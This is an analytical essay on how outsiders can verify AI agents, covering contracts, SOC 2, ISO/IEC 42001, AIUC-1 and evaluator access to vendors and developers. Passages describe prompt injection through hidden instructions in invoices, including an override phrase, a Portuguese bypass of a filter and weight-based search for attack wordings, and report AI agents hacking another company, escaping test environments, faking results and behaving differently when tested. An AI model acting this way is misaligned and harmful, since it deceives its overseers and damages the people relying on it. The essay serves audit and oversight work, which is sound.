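The caps are nearly as common in ordinary software contracts, so they are weak evidence about AI in particular. The missing warranties matter more. Without one, a customer whose agent platform fails to log the events listed in its documentation may have no simple claim for breach. These figures cover AI products in general, though, and contracts for agents may be improving. Mayer Brown's *Contracting for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026) describes a move towards the terms of outsourcing deals, with warranties, broader indemnities and audit rights. Courts may also hold vendors liable regardless of the contract. Jones Walker cites a case against Workday, which makes personnel software. In May 2025 a court allowed the case to proceed on behalf of applicants over 40 whom Workday's AI screening system had rejected.

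A larger difficulty is that liability only works if somebody discovers the fault. Suppose that repairing a logging fault would cost a vendor $200,000, each customer's contract caps damages at $100,000, and each customer has a one in ten chance of discovering the fault. The vendor then expects to lose at most $10,000 per customer by doing nothing, so it would need more than 20 customers before liability alone justified the repair. If customers had an even chance of discovering the fault, more than four would be enough. On this view, verification complements liability by helping to make the threat of it credible.

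Verification adds more when a failure leaves no loss that anyone can trace. If the procurement agent pays an invoice twice, the loss appears on the manufacturer's bank statement, so a warranty might protect the manufacturer fairly well without access to the vendor's logs. A warranty is less useful if an agent discloses a confidential file, because there may be no traceable loss to claim for. Reputation also protects customers less when they can't trace the harm. Bargury's talk did not get the Copilot fault fixed, whereas Korman's direct report led to a fix in about six weeks.

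The premise therefore needs rewording, because a claim that nobody else can check may still carry weight if a false one would probably come to light in some other way. That is often not true of claims about actions that leave no trace outside the vendor's systems.

### Accurate records of weak controls

A company could meet every requirement in this argument and still govern its agents badly. The manufacturer, for example, could keep complete, signed and true records while raising the payment limit to $10 million and appointing a buyer who approves every price difference within two seconds.

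Supporters can reply that they claim only that verifiable evidence is necessary for accountability, not that it is sufficient for good governance. That is true, and the records would help here, because an insurer who saw the two-second approvals would learn something that the written policy does not show. But the insurer has to see the approvals themselves, not just a certificate.

Certificates for AI governance could easily obscure the difference. Hillier (2026), in *AI Governance Verified*, argues that existing frameworks, including the international management standard ISO/IEC 42001, produce nothing that an outsider can verify, and proposes a cryptographic certificate. At the lowest of its three levels, a customer who verifies the certificate mainly confirms that the company has written policies, an inventory of its AI systems and a named person in charge. The proposal is an individual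 draft from Certisyn, the verification company whose web register came up earlier, and no standards body has adopted it.

*Position* recommends that governance frameworks demand only claims that current methods can support. The manufacturer could therefore also satisfy the argument by claiming less. It could state that its agent obeyed no instructions hidden in invoices during a particular test, and publish the test, instead of stating that the agent does not obey such instructions. The narrower claim is less reassuring, but an outsider could check it.

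### Every check ends in something trusted

An insurer that shouldn't take the vendor's word could also question why it should trust whoever signs the receipts, or the company that made the chip. Any chain of verification must eventually rely on something taken on trust, and the proposals are fairly explicit about what that is.

Figuera assumes that attackers don't hold the signing keys of legitimate services and that at least one service the agent calls is honest. The owner also relies on some organisation to run a registry that matches keys to services. Zhang assumes that the hardware works and that the kernel (the trusted core program that keeps the log) is correct, and excludes attackers with full administrator rights over the machine. That exclusion is reasonable for someone monitoring their own agent, but it matters a great deal when a company presents its log to outsiders, because the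 company is the administrator.

Zhang's kernel also records what agents claim to have done. Agents run programs outside the kernel and then submit the results. The kernel checks the format of each submission but not whether the output exists, so an agent could report work it never did and the log would preserve the false report. Hillier's draft requires the same evidence to produce the same certificate every time but does not specify the scoring method, so an outsider following the draft could not tell whether the scoring is sensible. *From Proposal to Verified Effect* (2026), which describes a control system for agents, states that the system's hashes reveal tampering but "are not third-party certification".

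The objection shows that outsiders must still trust someone, but the argument requires only that the evidence not rest on the vendor's word. A bank's record of a payment is more trustworthy than the vendor's because the bank gains nothing from a false entry and has its own reasons to keep accurate accounts. If the supplier's records match the bank's, the payment record can be false only if both are wrong or colluding.

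This reply works less well for what happens inside the agent. The bank can confirm that $8,000 left the account, but it has no record of the agent comparing the three documents or the buyer approving the difference. The mail provider has a record if the buyer approved it by email, but the vendor may have the only record of a button clicked on its own platform. Figuera concedes that an agent that acts without calling any outside service leaves no receipt. A deployer that wants independent evidence of approvals should therefore collect them in a system the vendor doesn't run.

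### In a dispute, on request, or by anyone

The conclusion of the argument is ambiguous, because "a third party can verify" could mean at least three things:

- **Checkable in a dispute.** Once someone alleges harm, a court, an arbitrator or an insurer's investigator can obtain the records and test whether they are genuine.
- **Checkable on request.** A customer, insurer or regulator, or an auditor working for one of them, can examine the evidence on agreed terms without first alleging that anything went wrong.
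- **Checkable by anyone.** The evidence, or a proof based on it, is public, and a stranger can verify it without asking permission.

The premises clearly support the weaker claim that outsiders must be able to check during a dispute, but that isn't enough. Nobody sues over a file they don't know an assistant opened, so a rule that released evidence only in disputes would have left the fault in Copilot undiscovered.

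That is the main reason to accept the middle version, at least where someone outside the company relies on the claim and would lose a lot if it were false. An auditor with a right to make requests could have run Datadog's test on any ordinary day. Audit rights like those Mayer Brown describes would be enough, provided they cover tests and original records as well as the vendor's summary. Where the people affected are too scattered to negotiate, like the applicants in the Workday case, a regulator or an auditor would have to make the request for them.

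The argument doesn't support the strong version as a general rule. It entitles people to evidence if they rely on the agent and could lose by it, and neither is true of most strangers. Publishing the manufacturer's records would also reveal its suppliers' prices, and even Figuera's encrypted receipts would publicly reveal which service signed each one. Outside services would also have to agree to take part. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero and says that services currently have no reason to issue receipts. That could change if regulators required receipts, if payment systems settled only with services that issued them, or if customers would pay more for them.

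Even the middle version would be excessive if applied to every action an agent takes. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes independently attested evidence at the moment of each consequential action, but leaves open which actions require it, calling that a matter of judgement and accountability. Such evidence is probably warranted for changing a supplier's bank details but not for moving a meeting. If the vendor or the deployer alone decides which actions to include, the insurer should ask to see which ones they left out.

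## The case for extending financial and IT audits to AI agents

A right to examine evidence on request helps only those with the time and skill to use it. An insurer that covers 500 manufacturers can't repeat Datadog's test on every agent platform its customers use. Accountants deal with this problem by having one qualified outsider examine a system and write an opinion that many others rely on.

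They argue that AI agents should come under the same arrangement. In July 2025 the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), which writes the US standards for such examinations, published a paper on AI assurance with its Canadian counterpart, CPA Canada. CPA Canada's press release for the paper, *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025), describes accountants as "uniquely positioned to help bridge the trust gap". According to Lexpert's *Accountants can help allay privacy, bias, misuse issues arising from AI*, supporters argue that most organisations already rely on SOC reports, the family of accountants' reports that includes SOC 2.

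A company that outsources its payroll can't inspect the provider's software, but it can read an accountant's report on the provider's controls. The accountant has to use criteria that readers can look up, gather enough evidence to support the opinion, and hold a licence. A firm that signs a careless opinion risks professional discipline and lawsuits. An agent that pays invoices is one more component of the systems these reports cover, so on this view accountants should apply their existing rules to agents before anyone writes new ones.

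An audit has a practical advantage over publishing evidence, because a vendor may be willing to show an accountant, under a duty of confidentiality, what it would never show hundreds of customers. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* notes that AI developers rarely let outsiders check their proprietary software.

Still, auditors would have a financial interest in this work, and their rules are less settled for agents than for payroll. An auditor licensed to examine controls may not be able to tell whether an agent resists hidden instructions. KPMG lists the audit team's competence among the AI issues that firms have to consider in SOC examinations. Auditors' liability is also limited, because the right of an outsider such as an insurer to sue a negligent auditor varies among US states.

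A vendor can already choose among three schemes or hold all of them. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026), Fieldguide, which sells AI agents to accounting firms, holds all three.

| | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A vendor's controls over a system that it has described | An organisation's way of managing its AI | Particular agents and the safeguards around them |
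| Examiner | An independent accounting firm | A certification body | The scheme's owner runs the tests, and an auditor it has accredited reviews the evidence |
| Frequency | Usually every year | Every three years, with yearly check-ups | Audit every year, tests every quarter |
| What a buyer may conclude | The listed controls were suitably designed and, in a Type 2 report, worked over a past period | The organisation has a process for finding and handling AI risks | The agent performed acceptably in a set of tests, and the vendor has the required safeguards |

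### What a SOC 2 report covers

Suppose the vendor of the procurement platform orders a SOC 2 examination. The vendor first decides which system to include and which categories to cover. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its trust services criteria* lists five: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every SOC 2 report covers security, but the other four are optional. The vendor can therefore leave out processing integrity, the category closest to what a buyer of a payment agent wants to know. It covers whether a system's processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised.

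The vendor's management then writes a description of the system, including its software, staff, data and controls. Management also signs an assertion that the description is accurate and that the controls meet the AICPA's trust services criteria for the chosen categories. The accountant examines both and gives an opinion. In a Type 1 report, the opinion covers the description and the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked throughout a period, often six or twelve months, so it is much more useful to someone relying on an agent that runs all year.

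A Type 2 report also lists each control, how the auditor tested it and what the auditor found. Say the vendor claims that two engineers approve every change to the agent's software. The auditor picks 25 of the year's changes and finds one that a single engineer released alone. The report lists this as an exception. The auditor then has to judge whether the vendor met the criterion anyway, perhaps because an automatic check flagged the change the next morning. If so, the overall opinion can still be clean, and a buyer who reads only the opinion will miss the exception.

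The manufacturer's insurer would learn from this report that the auditor examined 25 changes and what was wrong with one of them, but it wouldn't see the changes themselves. That is less detail than the previous argument required, but much more than a certificate provides. People outside the business relationship usually don't get the report, because accountants restrict SOC 2 reports to customers and other readers who know enough to interpret them.

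This format is harder to apply to agents in a few places, including the boundary of the system. A vendor that rents its model from another company can exclude that company's controls from the report and state what it assumes they are. The vendor also lists controls that customers have to operate themselves. The manufacturer chose the $10,000 payment limit, so the vendor's report might state only that customers are responsible for setting suitable limits.

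The report also describes only a past period. If it covers one calendar year and appears the following February, buyers will rely on it until the next one arrives, when its evidence will be more than a year old. Vendors often fill the gap with a letter stating that nothing important has changed, but no auditor has examined it, so buyers must again rely on the vendor's word for those months.

What an audit catches also depends on how closely the auditor tests. An auditor who confirmed that logging was switched on and that events were arriving would not have noticed the file names missing from Copilot's log. The auditor would have had to repeat Zack Korman's test to find that fault. The SOC 2 rules allow such a test but leave the choice of tests to the auditor. Baker Tilly's *AI controls for SOC 2 reports* lists access restrictions, anonymised data, and retention and deletion as examples of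 what a report on an AI system can cover. Those are sensible controls over data, but a buyer worried about payments also needs the auditor to test the agent's actions.

Accountants are concerned about the quality of some SOC work. Journal of Accountancy's *Performing an attest engagement* cites CPAs who warn that promises of "fast and easy" reports may compromise quality and objectivity. It also mentions ethics guidance on conflicts of interest with the software companies that help vendors prepare for SOC examinations. The AICPA has told the accountants who review one another's firms to look for problems in high-volume SOC 2 work, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. A careful SOC 2 report can still be valuable, but a buyer should check who wrote it.

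### ISO/IEC 42001 and the people who certify it

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines by which an organisation runs its AI. An organisation that follows it sets an AI policy, assesses risks and effects on people, assigns responsibilities, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. The organisation also states which of the controls in the standard's annex it applies, and gives reasons for leaving out the others.

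A certification body first reviews the documents, then visits or interviews the organisation to see whether people follow them. The certificate lasts three years, with a smaller audit at least once a year. ISO/IEC 42006, a separate standard for certification bodies, adds rules for AI to the general ones, including what an audit team has to know and how much time it should spend. National accreditation bodies, such as ANAB in the United States, check the certification bodies.

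An outside body accredits the firms that certify organizations against ISO/IEC 42001. Accounting and audit firms have begun to offer this certification. Schellman was the first certifier that ANAB accredited for the standard, and *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that another firm has since been accredited.

A buyer can conclude fairly little from the certificate about any particular agent, though. The manufacturer's vendor could have an excellent process for assessing AI risks, identify duplicate payments as a risk, make someone responsible for dealing with it, and still sell an agent that pays duplicate invoices. The certificate is better evidence of how the vendor will handle such a fault. A vendor with a working management system should notice it, investigate it and change something, whereas one without might just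 refund the customer.

### How AIUC-1 certification works

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched AIUC-1 in 2025 to cover agents' behaviour directly. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser counts more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society.

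Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes the process, which usually takes four to eight weeks:

1. The vendor and the assessor decide which agents to include. A vendor with several typically starts with the one that acts most freely, handles the most sensitive data or could do the most harm.
2. AIUC collects the vendor's policies, technical documents and test procedures, and looks for gaps.
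3. AIUC works with the vendor to fill the gaps, including by developing missing policies and safeguards.
4. AIUC tests the agent in production against attacks and other difficult situations. The tests look for invented answers, obedience to hidden instructions, data leaks, unsafe tool calls and harmful output.
5. An accredited auditor evaluates the evidence and decides whether the vendor meets the standard.

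Afterwards, AIUC retests the agent every quarter and the auditor returns once a year. Schellman was the first auditor, and the accounting firm Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation in November. A vendor with a certificate can buy insurance from AIUC against losses its agent causes.

AIUC-1 comes closer than the other two schemes to testing what the manufacturer needs to know. AIUC tests specifically for unsafe tool calls and prompt injection, and a quarterly test would detect some changes in behaviour after a model update that a yearly audit might miss for months. Vendors in fields close to the procurement example have adopted it. Bramwell (2026) reports in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* that BlackLine, which sells accounting software, called itself the first agentic platform for financial operations to earn the certificate.

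The published results contain little detail, however. KPMG (2026) announced that its agent platform, aIQ Capture, had earned the certificate after more than 900 technical tests, including tests for hallucinations and prompt injection. The announcement doesn't give the number of failures or explain what KPMG changed in response, so the 900 tests are hard to interpret. An insurer would want to see the failures in particular, because an agent that invents a supplier's address has a different fault from one that sends money to a stranger.

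### Who checks AIUC?

Zeltser considers an AIUC-1 report useful evidence that somebody tested agent-specific controls, but raises several objections. The standard does not define an AI agent, so vendors can choose which product to submit and which tools, data and setting the audit covers. The procurement vendor could submit an agent that only flags exceptions, then advertise the certificate to customers whose agent also releases payments.

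Vendors also choose their own auditors, and a slow, strict auditor may lose next year's work to a quick, lenient one. Zeltser acknowledges that SOC 2 has both weaknesses too, so they don't count against AIUC-1 in particular.

A more specific objection concerns AIUC itself, which writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares AIUC to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and issued inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Zeltser also cites Korman's argument that AIUC's arrangement creates a conflict of interest at every step.

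In Schellman's account of the process, AIUC helps the vendor fill its gaps and then tests the result, which is another conflict of interest. Accountants' independence rules forbid auditors from taking responsibility for designing controls they will later examine. Schellman states that it acts only as an assessor, not a consultant, which addresses the concern for the audit but not for AIUC's tests.

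Zeltser reports AIUC's founders' reply that their insurance business discourages lenient certification, because AIUC would bear losses on agents it had wrongly certified. This argument has some merit. An insurer pays when its judgement is wrong and learns from each claim how agents fail, whereas the rating agencies did not have to buy the bonds they rated.

How well the incentive works depends on the amounts. In an invented example, AIUC earns $40,000 a year from certifying an agent that ought to fail, and the agent has a 3% chance each year of causing a $1 million insured loss. AIUC's expected loss is $30,000, so it gains $10,000 by issuing the certificate, before counting the insurance premium. If it insures only half of the agents it certifies, the average expected loss falls to $15,000. If the insured loss were $5 million instead, insurance would make AIUC much stricter with the agents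 it covers. The founders' reply is therefore more convincing for a payment agent with large limits than for one that answers customers' questions. The incentive also covers only losses that lead to a claim, which excludes file leaks that customers never discover.

AIUC gets outside advice from a consortium of more than 250 security leaders from large companies. Many of them buy software from the vendors that AIUC certifies, so they have reason to want a strict standard. But some endorsements are less independent than they look. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit, contributes to the standard and now lets certified vendors display an AIUC-1 mark in its public registry. KPMG joined the consortium when it announced its own certificate.

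For now, a buyer has to do some of the checking. Zeltser suggests asking which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and requesting the results of the latest quarterly test, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Buyers should also check what testing supports the safety and society sections, where a vendor can meet some requirements with documents alone.

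### What the AICPA is changing

In October 2026, the AICPA announced an assurance certification with AIUC. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's own magazine, describes it as a pilot that should launch fully in early 2027.

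Combining SOC 2 with AIUC-1 makes sense in principle, since SOC 2 covers the vendor's controls over a period and AIUC-1 covers what the agent does under attack. It could also bring AIUC's work under the oversight of a profession with independence rules and a disciplinary system. Much depends on whether the accountant can examine how AIUC ran its tests and repeat some of them, or simply attaches the results. If the accountant only attaches the results, the buyer gets the same evidence in a more respectable-looking report. The AICPA will also have a stake in the success of a standard that its members are supposed to assess impartially.

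The other change is to SOC 2 itself. The trust services criteria in force date from 2017, with additional guidance from 2022. In October 2026 the AICPA published a draft that would reorganise them, merge overlapping criteria and remove some that are no longer needed. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, lists the new material on AI:

- AI governance
- monitoring of models
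- manipulation of prompts
- poisoning of data
- disclosure that a system's output is AI-generated
- management of training data
- risks from automated decisions

The AICPA is accepting comments on the draft criteria until 15 January 2027. If it approves them, they will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, though vendors may adopt them earlier. A buyer might therefore have to wait until early 2029 for a report that covers a full year under the new criteria.

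The draft lists these seven topics as "points of focus", which are considerations attached to a criterion. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that a company's controls don't have to address every point, as long as they meet the criterion itself in all important respects. A vendor could therefore receive a clean opinion under the new criteria without any control aimed specifically at prompt manipulation.

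That flexibility is reasonable in some cases. If the payment system blocks every payment until a person approves it, a hidden instruction in an invoice can do less damage, and the vendor may not need an elaborate filter. But a clean report under the 2027 criteria doesn't necessarily mean that anyone tested the agent against hidden instructions, so the buyer has to check the auditor's list for that test.

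The topics also focus more on models than on agents' actions. None specifically covers whether the log contains every tool call or whether an agent can widen its own permissions. The general criteria on access and monitoring also apply to agents, so an auditor could still test both, but the draft points to them less directly than to data poisoning. Commenters could usefully ask the AICPA to add them before January.

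In November the AICPA also proposed new criteria for the vendor's description of its system (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). The description sets the limits of the auditor's opinion, so confirming that it is accurate provides little assurance about an agent it mentions only briefly. A description useful to buyers would name the model and its supplier, list the agent's tools and permissions, and state which actions need a person's approval. The present criteria already require a Type 2 description to disclose significant changes during the period it covers. A new model should count as one, since it can alter an agent's behaviour more than most updates alter the behaviour of ordinary software.

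Early in the year, the AICPA (2026) proposed changes to the general standards for accountants' examinations, citing growing demand for opinions on subjects such as cybersecurity and governance. In *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2*, Bright Defense expects the changes to make SOC 2 auditors pay more attention to whether the evidence they receive is complete and reliable. That would help with auditing agents, whose logs often come straight from the vendor's platform.

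### The deployer's side

All of these reports mainly cover vendors, but most of the claims the manufacturer would make about its agent depend partly on the manufacturer's own settings and staff. If the manufacturer raises the agent's payment limit to $10 million, the vendor's SOC 2 report and AIUC-1 certificate remain valid.

A financial audit covers some of the controls around an AI agent. The agent posts payments to the manufacturer's accounts, so the manufacturer's financial auditor has to understand those controls, and at many listed companies the auditor also gives an opinion on them. The auditor can use a SOC 1 report, which covers the parts of a vendor's system that affect its customers' accounts. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA has also published a practice aid on how companies' use of AI in financial reporting affects an audit.

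But financial auditors look for errors large enough to mislead investors. If the manufacturer has annual sales of $400 million, its auditor might set that threshold at $2 million. The agent could then overpay 600 invoices by $3,000 each, a total of $1.8 million, without crossing it. Some harms, such as disclosing a customer's confidential designs, hardly appear in the accounts.

An insurer that wants more can ask the manufacturer to hire an accountant for a separate examination of its claims about the agent. The general standards allow this for almost any claim, if there are suitable criteria to measure it against. The claim that no payment above $10,000 went out without a second approval easily meets that condition, but the claim that the agent does not obey instructions hidden in suppliers' documents meets it only if the manufacturer specifies which attacks the accountant should try and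 how many failures it would accept.

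## The case that auditors need access inside the vendor

An accountant who sends the procurement agent 500 invoices with hidden instructions learns how it handles those 500. The vendor's engineers may already know a wording that gets the agent to follow such instructions, and the accountant might not find it by sending another 500. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that rigorous auditors have to examine the model itself and how its developer built it.

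### Four kinds of access

| Access | What the auditor can do | Use on the procurement agent |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only (black-box) | Send inputs and read outputs | Submit doctored invoices and see whether the agent pays |
| Partial internals (grey-box) | Also see some intermediate values, such as the probability of each possible next word | Notice that the agent refused to pay but came close to paying |
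| Full model internals (white-box) | Inspect the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), trace its computations and retrain a copy | Calculate which wording would most raise the chance of payment |
| Documents and staff (outside-the-box) | Read training data, code, internal test results and incident reports, and interview employees | Find out whether engineers already know of a wording that works |

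Access to documents and staff is separate from access to the model's internals, not a higher level of it. An auditor can read every incident report and talk to engineers without having the weights, or the reverse.

Casper and colleagues give several reasons why queries alone aren't enough for an audit. One is that an outsider can't test a system's parts separately. Suppose the agent ignores every hidden instruction in the test invoices. The model may have recognised them as tricks, or a filter may have deleted phrases like "ignore your earlier instructions" before the model read them. If the filter stopped them, a supplier who writes the same instruction in Portuguese might get through. An auditor who can switch the filter off can quickly find out whether the model resists the instructions without it.

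Access to the weights also improves the search for attacks. From outside, the auditor guesses a wording, watches the result and guesses again. With the weights, software can estimate how each small change to the invoice's text would shift the probability of payment, make the most harmful change and repeat. The auditor can also briefly retrain a copy of the model to see whether behaviour the developer trained away comes back easily. Experiments are needed to measure how much more an auditor finds by these methods.

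*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on queries, treating them as the minimum for any audit. Queries show how the actual system behaves, whereas documents may describe a system that the company has since changed. Queries also carry fewer risks than deeper access. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more than queries. Its position is more compatible with Casper and colleagues' than the titles suggest, because even an auditor with the vendor's whole archive would want to test the agent on some invoices.

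### What tests of the finished model miss

More recent arguments for access concern the model's development as well as the finished product. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists three limits of testing only the final version of a model:

- A model can do serious harm inside the developer's company before its release.
- Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs.
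- A model may recognise a test and behave differently in it.

Apollo, a lab that studies deception by AI systems, cites an incident in which OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The behaviour arose much earlier in development, so Apollo argues that testing the final version could not have caught it. The evaluator METR had already documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

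Apollo's first limit matters less to a manufacturer that buys a released product. The third matters more, because an agent that notices a made-up supplier name might handle test invoices more carefully than real ones. The manufacturer's own records are a partial defence. A year of real payments shows how the agent behaved when nobody was testing it, but not how it would respond to an attack that no supplier has tried.

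### Two proposals

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, proposes independent audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Auditors would verify the companies' safety and security claims and evaluate their practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. The audits would cover the whole organisation as well as its models.

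The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, so that readers can tell how rigorous an audit was. At AAL-1, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time. At AAL-4, they verify continuously, using methods that should still work if the company tries to deceive them.

Suppose the procurement vendor states in its brochure that independent auditors examined the model behind its agent. If they worked at AAL-1, the developer might have withheld an embarrassing incident report without their noticing, whereas at AAL-4 they should have had a good chance of detecting the omission. The manufacturer can't commission either kind of audit, since it probably has no contract with the model's developer, but it can ask the vendor which level the auditors worked at, which version of the model they examined and when.

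METR's proposal is narrower. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* separates alignment (whether models pursue aims their developers didn't intend), control (whether agents inside the company could do serious harm undetected) and the speed at which AI is accelerating AI research. In the alignment assessment it proposed on 14 October 2026, METR would analyse both the developer's internal incidents and whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment.

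The second part is needed because a low number of incidents is ambiguous. Suppose a developer's engineers notice that an agent sometimes marks invoices as matched without comparing them, and train it until it stops doing so in their tests. The agent may have learned to compare the documents, or to skip the comparison only in situations the tests don't cover. The incident count could fall in either case.

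To tell these apart, investigators would need transcripts of the agent's work, checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different stages of training), and the ability to run many queries on those checkpoints. If an early checkpoint skips the comparison everywhere and a later one skips it only on invoices unlike the tests, the training hid the fault. In *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), Apollo Research asks for similar material, along with the reward signals (scores for how good the model's attempts were during training) and a record of how the developer responded to warning signs.

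The manufacturer has none of this material, and if its vendor rents the model, the vendor may not have it either. METR's assessment could indicate whether the developer's own good test results are believable, but not whether the agent pays duplicate invoices. To benefit from such assessments, the manufacturer could require its vendor to pass on any that are published and to report any incident that affects the model. The vendor would need the same promise from the developer.

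### Which questions only the vendor can answer

| Question | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|
| Did an authorised buyer approve each price difference? | The manufacturer's email or approval system |
| Did any money go to an account that was not on file? | The bank's statements and the history of the manufacturer's master file |
| Can the agent change a supplier's bank details? | Permissions in the manufacturer's finance system |
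| Who at the vendor can edit the agent's log? | The vendor's access records and staff |
| Have other customers' agents obeyed hidden instructions? | The vendor's incident files |
| Which version of the model handled October's payments? | Release records at the vendor or the model's developer |
| Did training reward the agent for clearing invoices without checking them? | The developer's training records |

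Auditors can answer the first three questions without access inside the vendor, and those questions cover much of what could cost the manufacturer money on an ordinary day. So outside evidence can settle some of the questions that matter.

Evidence from outside the vendor is much weaker at showing why something happened and whether it will happen again than at showing what happened. If the agent sends $8,000 to the wrong account, the manufacturer's records can show the amount, the account and the missing approval, but they probably can't show whether the cause was an update that reached every customer that week. If the agent ran on protected hardware that signs a statement of which code it loaded, an auditor might eventually be able to confirm the model's version without access inside the vendor, but that wouldn't explain the fault.

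Inside access also doesn't guarantee that the vendor's records are accurate. A vendor could falsify its training records before the auditors arrive. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's evidence scale, which runs from 0 to 3, records that the vendor could have altered score only 1, however much the auditor sees.

An auditor could pick ten payments from the bank statements and ask the vendor, without notice, for everything it stored about them. The vendor would find it hard to prepare for a sample it didn't choose, and the auditor could compare the amounts and times in the vendor's records with the bank's.

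### Secrets, security and cost

Vendors have good reasons to limit outside access. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything about its safety work because some of the information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It has instead begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and letting METR publish its conclusions.

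The first results show that a company may still withhold much of the evidence from readers. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact anything non-public. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

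By contrast, a lighter review two weeks earlier, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication but redacted nothing. More access gave METR better evidence, but much of it was information Anthropic didn't want competitors to read.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks an evaluator's conclusion alone is a poor basis for public trust, because nobody has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Readers who see only the conclusion have to trust the evaluator's judgement as well as its honesty. This argument is strong for loss of control but weaker for payments, because accountants have long-established ways to check whether someone approved a payment. An insurer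 therefore loses less by reading only the accountant's opinion.

Every auditor with access is another target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole one of the keys it uses to access public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

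Confidentiality rules reduce this risk. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Casper and colleagues also propose technical, physical and legal safeguards. For example, auditors can inspect a model in a secure room at the vendor and leave with only notes, or send their analyses to the vendor's servers, which return the results but never the weights. But the vendor controls the room and the servers, so the auditors need a way to confirm that they are studying the model customers use.

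Cost is a problem mainly if every customer wants its own inspection. Suppose an assessment takes $2 million of auditors' and engineers' time. A vendor with 1,000 customers could share one report among them for $2,000 each, but 1,000 separate assessments would cost $2 billion. A startup with 20 customers would have to charge each one $100,000 even for a shared report. Requiring full access for every agent would therefore favour large vendors, so it makes more sense to reserve such access for widely used models and agents that can do a lot of damage.

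### Access that the vendor can take back

An evaluator that depends on a company's permission has a reason not to annoy it. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an assessment involving Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that its reliance on good relations with the companies shaped the process and some of its judgement calls. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Some METR staff also have close social ties to employees of AI companies, which Gyges thinks would disqualify many of them under the rules for accountants.

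In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR asked people not to describe it as having audited GPT-4 or Claude, because it lacked the access for a proper evaluation and had no right to disclose its findings outside the labs. Its present terms are better, and it accepts no payment for its assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models. It has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This disagreement is some evidence that METR has not been captured by the companies it assesses, though a company might tolerate disagreement about a threshold more easily than a finding that it should withdraw a product.

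Voluntary terms can also shrink. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September 2026 to give embedded evaluators employee-level access. In November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements as valuable but judges that they fall short of the pledge. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such arrangements may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

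A legal right of access would make auditors less dependent on vendors' cooperation. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose AI model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses. The accompanying code of practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't specify what that means in practice.

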